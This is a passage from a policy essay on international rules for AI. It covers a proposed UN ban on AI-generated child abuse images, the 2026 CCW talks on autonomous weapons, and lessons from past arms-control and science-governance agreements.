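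A ban on using AI to make sexual images of children needs a different forum, one that includes as many countries as possible. Anyone with an ordinary computer and a downloaded model can make these images, and a website hosting them can move to whichever country has the weakest law. The G7's members can coordinate their police forces, but a site hosted outside the G7 would be beyond their reach.

It also has an unusually good chance of getting them. Child protection is the most specific of the four areas of convergence from Geneva, the G7's leaders have made similar promises, and Guterres has proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge. States could also build on a protocol to the Convention on the Rights of the Child that the General Assembly adopted in 2000. It requires its parties to criminalize producing and distributing child pornography, which it defines as any representation, "by whatever means",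 of a child in real or simulated sexual activity. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including the United States and China, and China has never joined so many countries in a treaty on AI.

The Assembly could begin with a resolution declaring that the protocol covers images made with AI. That would take a few months and need only a majority, though it would not bind a state that disagreed. States could then negotiate duties for companies that supply image generators, perhaps modelled on the safeguards the EU now requires.

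The hardest argument would be over images that show no real child. Some countries treat them as abuse material, but the US Supreme Court struck down part of a federal ban on such images in 2002 because it restricted free speech. Negotiators could leave that question to national law at first and agree on images of identifiable children, where the harm to a victim is plain. If the United States still refused to accept duties for companies, other states could go ahead without it, and American companies would have to follow the rules to sell in those states.

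## Negotiating by consensus: the case of autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for longer than any other single use of AI. An autonomous weapon system identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. A drone is autonomous in this sense if it searches a valley by itself and attacks whatever its software takes for a tank, but not if a soldier steers it onto the tank. While Anthropic tried to keep its model out of such weapons by contract, diplomats in Geneva were trying to write rules for every country's weapons. By November 2026 most of the governments there wanted to negotiate a treaty, but a single objection was enough to prevent it in that forum.

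### From the first talks to a draft

That forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties can restrict a weapon by adding a protocol, as they did with blinding lasers, and each state chooses which protocols to join. Experts have worked on autonomous weapons there since 2014, and in 2019 the countries involved agreed on 11 principles, according to Swissinfo. One is that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. The principles don't forbid any particular weapon, and an attempt to move on to a treaty failed at the parties' Review Conference in 2021.

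In 2023 the parties told a Group of Governmental Experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be. This let opponents of a treaty take part without conceding that there would be one. For the first time, the Group had a three-year mandate, according to a briefing by the Government of the Netherlands. It was to finish before the end of 2025 if possible, but needed until September 2026.

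The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the Group and drafted a "rolling text", which he revised from session to session. He divided it into boxes, each covering one element of a possible agreement, as Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) describes. The convention parties' formal meetings contributed less. Their 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

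Support for the draft grew quickly. Automated Decision Research, which monitors states' positions for the campaign Stop Killer Robots, counted 46 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the text by the end of 2025 in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Another 26 said so in March 2026 and four more at the final session, bringing the total to 76. But the delegations that spoke most were not typical. Russia spoke most often in March, and of the 26 most active countries, eight opposed a binding instrument, 13 supported one and five had not declared a position.

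### What the text covers

The Group agreed on its text on 5 September 2026. According to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), the 128 countries settled on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The text is not binding.

The drafts described autonomous weapons as combinations of weapons and technical components that can identify or select a target, and attack it, without a person intervening. This definition excludes software that proposes targets for an officer to approve. The US military aims to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian. At that rate, one officer approving every decision would have 3.6 seconds for each, while a hundred officers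 sharing the work would have six minutes for each, which might be enough for a real check. The definition excludes both cases because a human approves the attack.

The drafts also divided autonomous weapons into those to ban and those to regulate, an approach Switzerland has long favoured. Switzerland wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot meet the requirements of international humanitarian law, which limits how armies may fight, and to regulate the rest. A drone swarm that attacked anyone carrying a metal object would be banned because it could not tell a rifle from a walking stick. A warship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself would be lawful, but its crew might have to limit where and for how long it operates, and be able to stop it.

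This division is weak because the ban covers only weapons that are already illegal to use. Stop Killer Robots also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, even if the weapons can distinguish soldiers from civilians. That rule would be clearer, but armies would find it much harder to accept.

Most of the argument over the permitted weapons was about how much a human must do. The drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Under that wording, an army could reasonably supervise a missile defence system at sea less closely than an armed drone over a town, but each army could also decide for itself what the context requires.

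Campaigners were unhappy with the result. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) calls the Group's September report heavily watered down. He works for Lex International, which advocates a treaty, so he is not neutral. But the change matters when counting support for the report, because the 76 states had endorsed versions discussed before the final session and may have liked the last one less.

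### Is existing law enough?

Governments that oppose a treaty say existing law already covers these weapons. Humanitarian law applies to every weapon, whether or not a person pulls the trigger. It requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and to take precautions. On this view, a commander who launches a drone that can't tell a school bus from a tank is already breaking the law, and a new treaty might forbid systems that make fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers do. Russia argued at the Review Conference that existing law covers these weapons, according to the legal news site Jurist, and cited its own 2024 paper on balancing humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. The United States prefers voluntary norms.

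The other side replies that the existing rules assume somebody is judging each attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop humanitarian law, says in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that people who use these weapons will probably not know who or what they will strike, or when and where.

Suppose a commander sends a drone to hunt tanks around a town for six hours. The roads are empty when he launches it. Four hours later, it finds a tank parked beside a full bus and fires. One lawyer could argue that his decision was reasonable given what he knew at the time. Another could argue that nobody can weigh civilian harm against military gain four hours in advance, and that he should have set a shorter limit. The law supports both arguments, because it sets no specific limits on how long a weapon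 may search or over how large an area.

So the law probably lets us condemn the worst attacks without settling how much control commanders should keep. Supporters of a treaty only need to show that armies will apply the basic principles in very different ways, even if the principles themselves have no gap, and the example suggests that they would. Opponents have a good point about detail, since a six-hour limit that is far too long over a town might be needlessly short for a ship in an empty ocean. A useful protocol would have to set different limits for different settings.

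### The Review Conference of November 2026

In autumn 2026, 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). At most 30 UN members opposed it, abstained or stayed away. Few states have voted against such resolutions, but the opponents have come to include more of the powerful ones. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against in 2024, and the United States and Israel joined them in 2025.

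The vote in New York could not bind the CCW's parties, who met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Three European countries (Ireland, Austria and Belgium) joined Brazil, Mexico, Panama and New Zealand in leading the campaign for a binding protocol, which they wanted to negotiate within a year. An Irish-led coalition of 50 states had already proposed 25 days of talks over three sessions in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Early in the week, a clear majority backed a slower proposal for a protocol by 2028.

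Some countries' positions were unclear. France and Germany belonged to the coalition of 50, yet the Guardian later listed them with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as countries that wanted a non-binding agreement. They may have been willing to negotiate a treaty without being sure they would join it. China expressed support for a new protocol or willingness to consider one. This might require few concessions from China, because in 2022 it proposed banning only weapons that had all of several extreme features, including being impossible to stop after launch.

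Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening, diplomats had put the main parts of the proposal in square brackets to mark wording they had not agreed on. Løvold followed the changes through the last night.

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
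| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | First a protocol, then an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument |

The conference ended just before five in the morning. The Group of Governmental Experts now has until the end of 2028 to write the instrument, and the parties will decide only then whether to make it binding.

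The United States and Russia both resisted a binding mandate. The Americans wanted five years to work out a mandate, but diplomats told the Guardian that the US delegation was looking for a statement everyone could accept, while they accused Russia of filibustering. Russia's chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind, and at the end Russia objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its resistance is hard to square with its argument that existing law is sufficient. A text that mainly codified that law should have been fairly harmless, unless Russia expected the details to rule out weapons it has or wants.

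"Elaborate" is a weaker word than "negotiate", but it doesn't exclude a treaty. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored the General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the treaty five years later. But that mandate specified a convention, so losing the word "protocol" in Geneva probably mattered more than losing "negotiate".

### The arithmetic of a veto

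Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). If the CCW decided by a two-thirds majority and all 128 parties voted, a proposal would need 86 votes.

Only parties to the convention could vote, and some of the 98 states may not be parties. The proposal would still have had the 86 votes it needed for two thirds if no more than 12 of them were non-parties. Of the 76 states counted earlier as ready to negotiate on the Dutch text, 70 were parties. If the proportion is the same here, about 90 of the 98 are parties.

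| Rule | Votes needed if all 128 parties vote | Enough with 98? | Enough with 90? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 65 | Yes | Yes |
| Two thirds | 86 | Yes | Yes |
| Three quarters | 96 | Yes | No |
| Consensus | No objection from anyone | No | No |

These figures are generous, because a government that is "open to" negotiations might still vote against them. With 90 parties in favour, five defections would lose the two-thirds majority.

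Consensus is harder to reach in a large group, even when nearly every state is reasonable. Suppose each state has a 1% chance of objecting to any given text, independently of the others. Seven states, as in the G7, would reach consensus about 93% of the time (0.99^7), but 128 states would do so only about 28% of the time (0.99^128). Real objections are not independent, since allies tend to object to the same things, but the number of possible objectors still helps explain why negotiators keep removing anything that might upset a state.

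The CCW's record is poor. The Guardian reported that the CCW has made no new law regulating weapons for 30 years. That overlooks a 2003 protocol on clearing up unexploded munitions, but the protocol doesn't restrict the use of any weapon.

The great advantage of consensus in arms control is that the states most able to build a weapon are more likely to keep negotiating if nobody can outvote them. This matters because a weak rule that binds Russia and the United States could save more lives than a strict one that binds only Austria and Panama.

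But a state doesn't need a veto to avoid being bound by a CCW protocol, because it can choose not to join. The veto lets it stop other countries from making a rule for themselves in that forum. A government might still have an honest reason to want this power. For example, if America's allies joined a strict treaty, they might refuse to take part in joint operations with American autonomous weapons. This is a reason to let the United States argue its case and propose changes, but a weak reason to let it or Russia prevent nearly a hundred other governments from starting to negotiate.

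### A step forward, or two years lost

Switzerland presided over the conference through its ambassador, Julien Thöni, who worked on the mandate with his Peruvian colleague Elmer Schialer Salcedo. The Swiss foreign ministry calls the result a "significant step forward" and says it proves that progress is possible despite geopolitical tensions. Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026) gives the fullest account of the ministry's defence. The ministry says that all the main military powers took part and agreed to draw up an instrument, and that most states wanted a binding mandate but the consensus rule made that impossible for now. It admits that the main work is still to be done.

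The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, also spoke of a "significant achievement" but conceded that people might see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). In 2023, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross urged states to finish negotiating a treaty by the end of 2026, according to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*. States are at least two years behind that deadline.

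Critics were blunter. ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. Beatrice Fihn, founder of Lex International, said states were putting off the decision for two more years. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties against cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, said states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

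Comparing the new mandate with the 2023 one partly supports both sides. The experts previously had to write elements of an instrument and now have to write the instrument itself, which is progress. But the parties left its legal force open in both 2023 and 2026, and they could not agree even to mention prohibitions. "Significant" is therefore too strong a word, though the presidency could hardly have got much more, since its only alternative was to end with nothing.

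Delay matters more because these weapons are past the design stage. Brazil's delegate told the conference that armies are already using them. Activists cited by ABC News are more cautious, saying the weapons have been used in a few instances but not widely. If the activists are right, there may still be time to agree on a rule before many armies depend on the weapons, but probably not much.

### Stay, move or leave

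The states that want a treaty can stay in the CCW until 2028. Switzerland called it the most suitable forum in a 2025 statement, and the experts could at least produce a complete text there. But in 2028, any one party could accept the whole text and still refuse to let it become a protocol.

Governments that want a treaty could instead ask the General Assembly to open negotiations. No state has a veto there, and the more than 60 UN members that do not belong to the CCW could take part. Their exclusion caused an argument on the last day in Geneva, when the Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair. If the Assembly treated the question as one of peace and security, the proposal would need a two-thirds majority, or 129 votes if all 193 members voted. Automated Decision Research lists 130 states that have expressed general support for a binding instrument, which is a thin margin, although abstentions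 would lower the number required. The 163 votes for this autumn's resolution are less reliable evidence, because voting for a resolution commits a government to much less than negotiating a treaty does.

The UN General Assembly has adopted a treaty over a few states' objections before. In 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that worked by consensus. Its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to three. But Russia has never signed the treaty, and the United States signed without ratifying it.

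The third possibility is to move the talks outside the UN altogether, as the campaign against landmines did in the 1990s. A group of willing governments could choose its own voting rule, ban weapons that target people, and perhaps finish within Docherty's 15 months. It would also have to find a host and pay for the talks. Løvold thinks serious states will now have to look outside the CCW. They would lose any chance of bargaining with Russia and the United States in the same room, but may not value that chance much after the last night in Geneva.

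The majority doesn't have to choose yet. It could work on the text in the CCW and announce now that it will take the matter to the General Assembly if there is no protocol by the end of 2028. An opponent can delay without consequence as long as the other states have no alternative forum. A deadline would probably not change the position of Russia, which might welcome a treaty it can ignore. It could have more effect on France, Germany and South Korea, and perhaps on the United States, because a government that expects its allies to join a treaty has good reason to help write it.

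## What weapons treaties show

Governments that want to ban some autonomous weapons without Russia and the United States can cite the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which neither country joined. Canada and its partners finished the treaty in 14 months. But five European states have left it since December 2025 because they want mines to defend themselves against Russia.

People who favour rules on AI often cite weapons treaties as proof that countries can give up dangerous technology. The table compares six attempts, one of which never became a treaty. The times run roughly from the first serious proposal to the adoption or signing of a text.

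| | What it restricts | Main backers | Time taken | Who checks | Parties, and who stayed out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Atomic weapons and the means of making them | United States | Failed after six months | An international authority | None; the Soviet Union refused | Arms race |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The spread of nuclear weapons | United States, Soviet Union, Ireland | Seven years | International inspectors | 191; not India, Israel or Pakistan | Nine nuclear-armed states |
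| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Making and keeping biological weapons | Britain, United States | Under four years | No inspectors | Nearly 190; not Israel or Egypt | A huge secret Soviet programme |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Making, keeping and using chemical weapons | Western states, later the Soviet Union | Twelve years | International inspectors | 193; not Egypt, Israel, North Korea or South Sudan | Declared stockpiles destroyed; some later attacks |
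| Protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | Using or transferring lasers designed to blind | Sweden, the Red Cross | Nine years | No inspectors | About 110; not Iran or North Korea | No confirmed use in battle |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Anti-personnel mines | Canada, Norway, Austria, campaigners | 14 months | Members' own reports, and campaigners | About 160; not China, India, Russia or the United States | Over 55 million mines destroyed; five members left |

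### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up on certain conditions. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the UN's Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, and would license and inspect other atomic plants. Countries that broke the rules would face swift punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

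The order of the steps in the Baruch Plan favoured the United States. The Soviet Union would have had to allow a survey of its resources at the start, while the United States kept its bombs until the end. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe this as a hidden American veto, because Washington could have learned what the Soviet Union had and then abandoned the process. Five days after Baruch presented the plan, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed starting with disarmament instead. All countries would destroy their atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, though only the United States had any, and each country would punish violations under its own law.

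The commission approved Baruch's plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing because the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's later view that Stalin would never have given up the bomb. Inspectors thorough enough to rule out a secret Soviet bomb would also have learned where the Soviet plants were, which would have helped the Americans attack them. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a scheme that would have satisfied both sides.

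American officials also felt little urgency. Many expected to keep their nuclear monopoly for years, partly because they thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and modern industry. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, surprised most of them.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

By the 1960s both superpowers had large arsenals and a common interest in stopping other countries from building their own. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to pursue disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire any, and in return the treaty recognised their right to civilian nuclear technology.

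Members without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors check these declarations using measurements, cameras and seals. Inspection is feasible because a bomb needs scarce material that is hard to make and can be weighed. The agency counts 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium as enough for one bomb. In 2024 its staff carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 facilities. The IAEA says its inspections cover only selected facilities in the five recognised nuclear powers.

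Iraq exposed a serious weakness in this system. Inspectors had concentrated on whether the country's declarations were correct, and they missed a secret nuclear weapons programme. In 1991, after the Gulf War, investigators found that the programme had a complete bomb design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* The agency now also looks for material that a country has left out of its declarations, and more than 130 countries have accepted a protocol that gives inspectors wider powers. Inspectors still largely missed a Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

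President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and none of them built a bomb while under the full inspections that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires of members without nuclear weapons. North Korea came closest, but it announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003, three years before its first test. Sceptics argue that the treaty merely records a choice countries had already made, because they join when they don't want a bomb.

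The statistics give some support to both views. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that six of 13 studies linked the treaty to less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant link. In one of the most careful studies, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu compared members with similar non-members and estimated that a member had a 1.14% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65% for a non-member. They could not observe what governments secretly wanted, so the treaty may not explain the whole difference. It probably explains some of it, because inspections make a secret programme riskier to start, and a government that expels inspectors alerts its rivals.

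The members find it much harder to agree on anything new. In May 2026 their five-yearly conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* traces the failures to American objections in 2015, Russian objections in 2022 and a quarrel between the United States and Iran in 2026. An early draft of the 2026 document mentioned keeping human control over nuclear weapons, but the final draft did not, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The existing duties still apply, but governments will probably have to look outside these conferences for a ban on letting AI launch missiles.

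### Biological and chemical weapons

A treaty on biological or chemical weapons has to leave hospitals, laboratories and factories free to work, so both conventions base their bans on purpose. A laboratory may keep anthrax to develop a vaccine, but only in types and amounts that have a peaceful justification. This wording also covers germs and poisons invented after the conventions were written. A rule on AI could likewise forbid help with pathogens except for medical or protective research, although a developer can't easily tell why somebody is asking.

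The main sponsors of the Biological Weapons Convention had already given up the weapons it banned. Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* recounts that the United States ended its programme in November 1969, Britain had abandoned its own, and the Soviet Union dropped its objections to a treaty in 1971. The convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

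The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention on a large scale. It was expanding its weapons programme when it signed, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), testimony to the US Congress, puts the number of research, development and production facilities at 40 to 50. Some belonged to Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. When anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after an insider defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, partly admitted the violation in 1992.

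Governments spent much of the 1990s negotiating a system of inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would fail to catch violators and would expose commercial and defence secrets. Member states are trying again to strengthen the convention, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs lists the next session for 7 to 11 December 2026. CBW Events, a service that follows these talks, reports that some delegates already wonder whether another forum would work better.

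**The chemical convention.** This treaty took three times as long to negotiate and has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Eight countries declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors verified that all of it was destroyed. The United States finished last, in July 2023, 11 years after a deadline that the members had already extended. Companies that handle certain dangerous chemicals must declare them and accept inspections. The chemical industry helped design these rules and largely supported them, because it had a large legitimate business to protect and earned almost nothing from nerve agents.

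Inspectors have had less success with weapons that governments hide. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but a joint inquiry by the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) found that the Syrian government used the nerve agent sarin in 2017. Russia vetoed the renewal of that inquiry in the Security Council. But Russia had no veto among the convention's members, who voted 82 to 24 in June 2018 to let the OPCW identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria.

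These two histories suggest that inspections help, but they are not a fair test. Biological weapons are easier to hide than chemical ones, because chemical arsenals weigh thousands of tonnes, while a biologist can grow a weapon from a tiny sample using equipment that also makes vaccines. Inspectors might therefore have missed much of the Soviet biological programme. Governments also completed the chemical convention just after the Cold War, when Moscow had become much more willing to admit foreign inspectors.

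### Blinding lasers and landmines

Countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) banned blinding lasers in 1995, despite the consensus rule that has delayed a treaty on autonomous weapons. By then a Chinese company was offering a portable laser that could damage eyes, and the US Army was developing one. The Pentagon had resisted a ban, but it changed its policy that year and accepted a narrow one.

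The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. Members may not use or transfer these weapons, but they may make and keep them. Armies may also still use lasers to aim weapons or to dazzle people temporarily. China, Russia and the United States have all joined. The ban may have helped keep blinding lasers off the battlefield, but armies had little need of them because they had many other ways to disable a soldier. Armies have fewer substitutes for autonomous drones, particularly where jamming cuts the link between remotely controlled drones and their pilots.

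Landmines were already in wide use when campaigners set out to ban them. In May 1996, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed only to tighten restrictions on mines, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban outside that convention. By December 1997, 122 states had signed the resulting treaty. Its members report on their stockpiles every year, and campaigners publish their own survey, which also covers countries outside the treaty. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013, but rose above 6,000 in 2024.

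The ban on anti-personnel mines may have influenced some countries that never joined. The United States has hardly laid any since 1991, although it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. But Russia has mined large areas of Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided that they could not defend their borders under a rule that Russia ignored. They gave the required six months' notice and had left the treaty by the end of February 2026.

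About 160 countries remain in the landmine treaty, and the mines they destroyed can't hurt anyone. But the countries that left were the ones for which keeping the promise had become risky. Members of a treaty on autonomous weapons could face the same problem, and they could reverse course faster, because they might only need new software for drones they already own, whereas a country that returns to landmines has to buy or make them.

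### How far AI resembles these weapons

As with nuclear technology in 1946, rival powers are competing to develop AI, the science is moving quickly, and the same knowledge has civilian benefits that governments don't want to lose. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them justify the comparison by the size of the possible harm.

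The differences make AI harder to control:

- **Nothing as easy to count as uranium.** A trained model is a file that people can copy in any number. The nearest equivalent to uranium is the advanced chip, which is why Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want inspectors to track chips. But chips give off no radiation to detect, and once a developer has released a model's files, tracking the chips that trained it comes too late.
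- **Private makers.** States controlled and paid for early nuclear technology, whereas companies lead in AI.
- **High commercial value.** Nobody built an industry on blinding lasers. AI was already a major economic technology when Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021.
- **No obvious point at which a country has enough.** Once a country can retaliate after a surprise nuclear attack, extra warheads add little. Zaidi and Dafoe see no such plateau for AI.
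- **No Hiroshima.** By 1946 everyone knew what an atomic bomb could do to a city. Experts still disagree about the worst dangers of AI.

These differences matter most for a rule that would limit AI development as a whole, and less for rules about some particular uses. A developer loses few customers by refusing to help with nerve agents, and no company makes money from letting software launch a nuclear missile. The most useful precedent therefore depends on what the rule would limit.

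| Proposed rule on AI | Closest weapons case | What is similar | What is harder for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI decision to launch nuclear weapons | Blinding lasers | Little commercial value; states could agree before wide use | Rivals can't easily inspect launch systems |
| No help with making pathogens | Biological convention | Almost no government defends the weapon | Companies must stop users whose purpose they can't see |
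| No autonomous weapons that target people | Mine Ban Treaty | Willing states could start alone | Members could return to the weapons quickly |
| A limit on training the most powerful models | Baruch Plan and NPT | The main input is scarce and physical | Huge military and commercial value |

Social scoring has no good equivalent among the six, because weapons treaties mainly protect countries from each other.

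### Discouraging and hopeful readings

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that states could give up chemical and biological weapons because these were unreliable, hard to control and often worse than conventional ones. It argues that AI has no such drawback, and that the same models, training methods and hardware serve soldiers and civilians. This explains much of the treaty record, including the ban on blinding lasers, but it explains the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty less well. Nuclear weapons are extremely powerful, yet dozens of countries that could build them have not done so.

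Optimistic writers focus on the weapons treaties that include inspections. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention the strongest precedents for AI because they combine legal duties with technical inspections and international oversight. *Our WMD treaties are working* concludes that the nuclear, chemical and biological agreements have curbed the spread and use of these weapons. The destroyed stockpiles and the small number of nuclear powers support that conclusion. But most NPT members accepted inspections to show that they were not building nuclear weapons, whereas the leading AI powers would have to accept inspections of a technology they are building as fast as they can.

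Other scholars disagree about whether inspectors could verify compliance even if governments let them in. Hatz reports widespread doubts about copying the IAEA, because software changes quickly and is difficult to monitor. Mauricio Baker, a researcher in her review, thinks the difficulties could shrink to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled if governments focus on chips and prepare the methods in advance. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) takes nuclear arms control as its main model, but concludes that traditional arms control is not ready for military AI.

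Hatz thinks nuclear history can be useful even where AI is different, because it shows which plans to avoid. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work she reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. A freeze on AI development today could meet the same objection. American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), so China could see a freeze as a way to make that lead permanent. The United States might object too, if it expected to pull further ahead.

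None of the arms and environmental agreements Finke surveyed specifies when its purpose has been achieved and the whole treaty ends, though many let a single member leave. Having no such end condition suits a ban on poison gas, which nobody expects to become safe. A limit on AI training would need a way to loosen as safety research improves, or members would have more reason to leave. Finke recommends that the limit last for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for resuming development, and that any state wanting to leave early give four months' notice.

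Zaidi and Dafoe draw the more hopeful lesson from the 1940s that a frightening new technology can make radical proposals respectable. Senior American officials seriously considered handing atomic energy to an international authority, an idea that would have sounded absurd a few years earlier. But by the middle of 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the US administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating mainly for propaganda.

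## What agreements on civilian technologies show

Weapons treaties are only a partial guide to AI, because most uses of AI are civilian and people would lose something by giving them up. Scientists and governments have faced the same difficulty with gene splicing, human cloning, gene editing and the chemicals in old refrigerators. Every country has joined a treaty on the refrigerator chemicals. Nearly every government wanted to ban the same use of cloning, but they failed to write a treaty.

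### Gene splicing and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut a piece of DNA out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, so he put the experiment off. In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments, such as those that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

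About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to end the pause. They sorted experiments by estimated risk and set precautions for each level. Riskier work needed sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and the participants agreed to keep postponing a few experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these recommendations into conditions for its grants. It began relaxing the conditions a few years later, as evidence grew that most of the experiments were safe.

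The pause held because the scientists who asked for it were among those who wanted to do the experiments. They worked in a small number of laboratories, depended on public money and had no products to sell. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter gathered more than 30,000 signatures, but no leading developer paused. Few of the signatories ran the companies concerned, and those companies had billions of dollars at stake.

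Critics later objected that the biologists had left out the public. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had decided to impose and lift the pause. The organisers had also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. This probably helped the participants agree in less than four days, but it postponed questions that affected everyone else.

Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did get a say in 1976, when the city council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a board of local people to study them. After several months the board recommended allowing the work with some extra safeguards, and the council agreed. The researchers lost a little time, which seems justified by the consent they gained from the people living next to their laboratories.

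### Human cloning: a ban that everyone wanted

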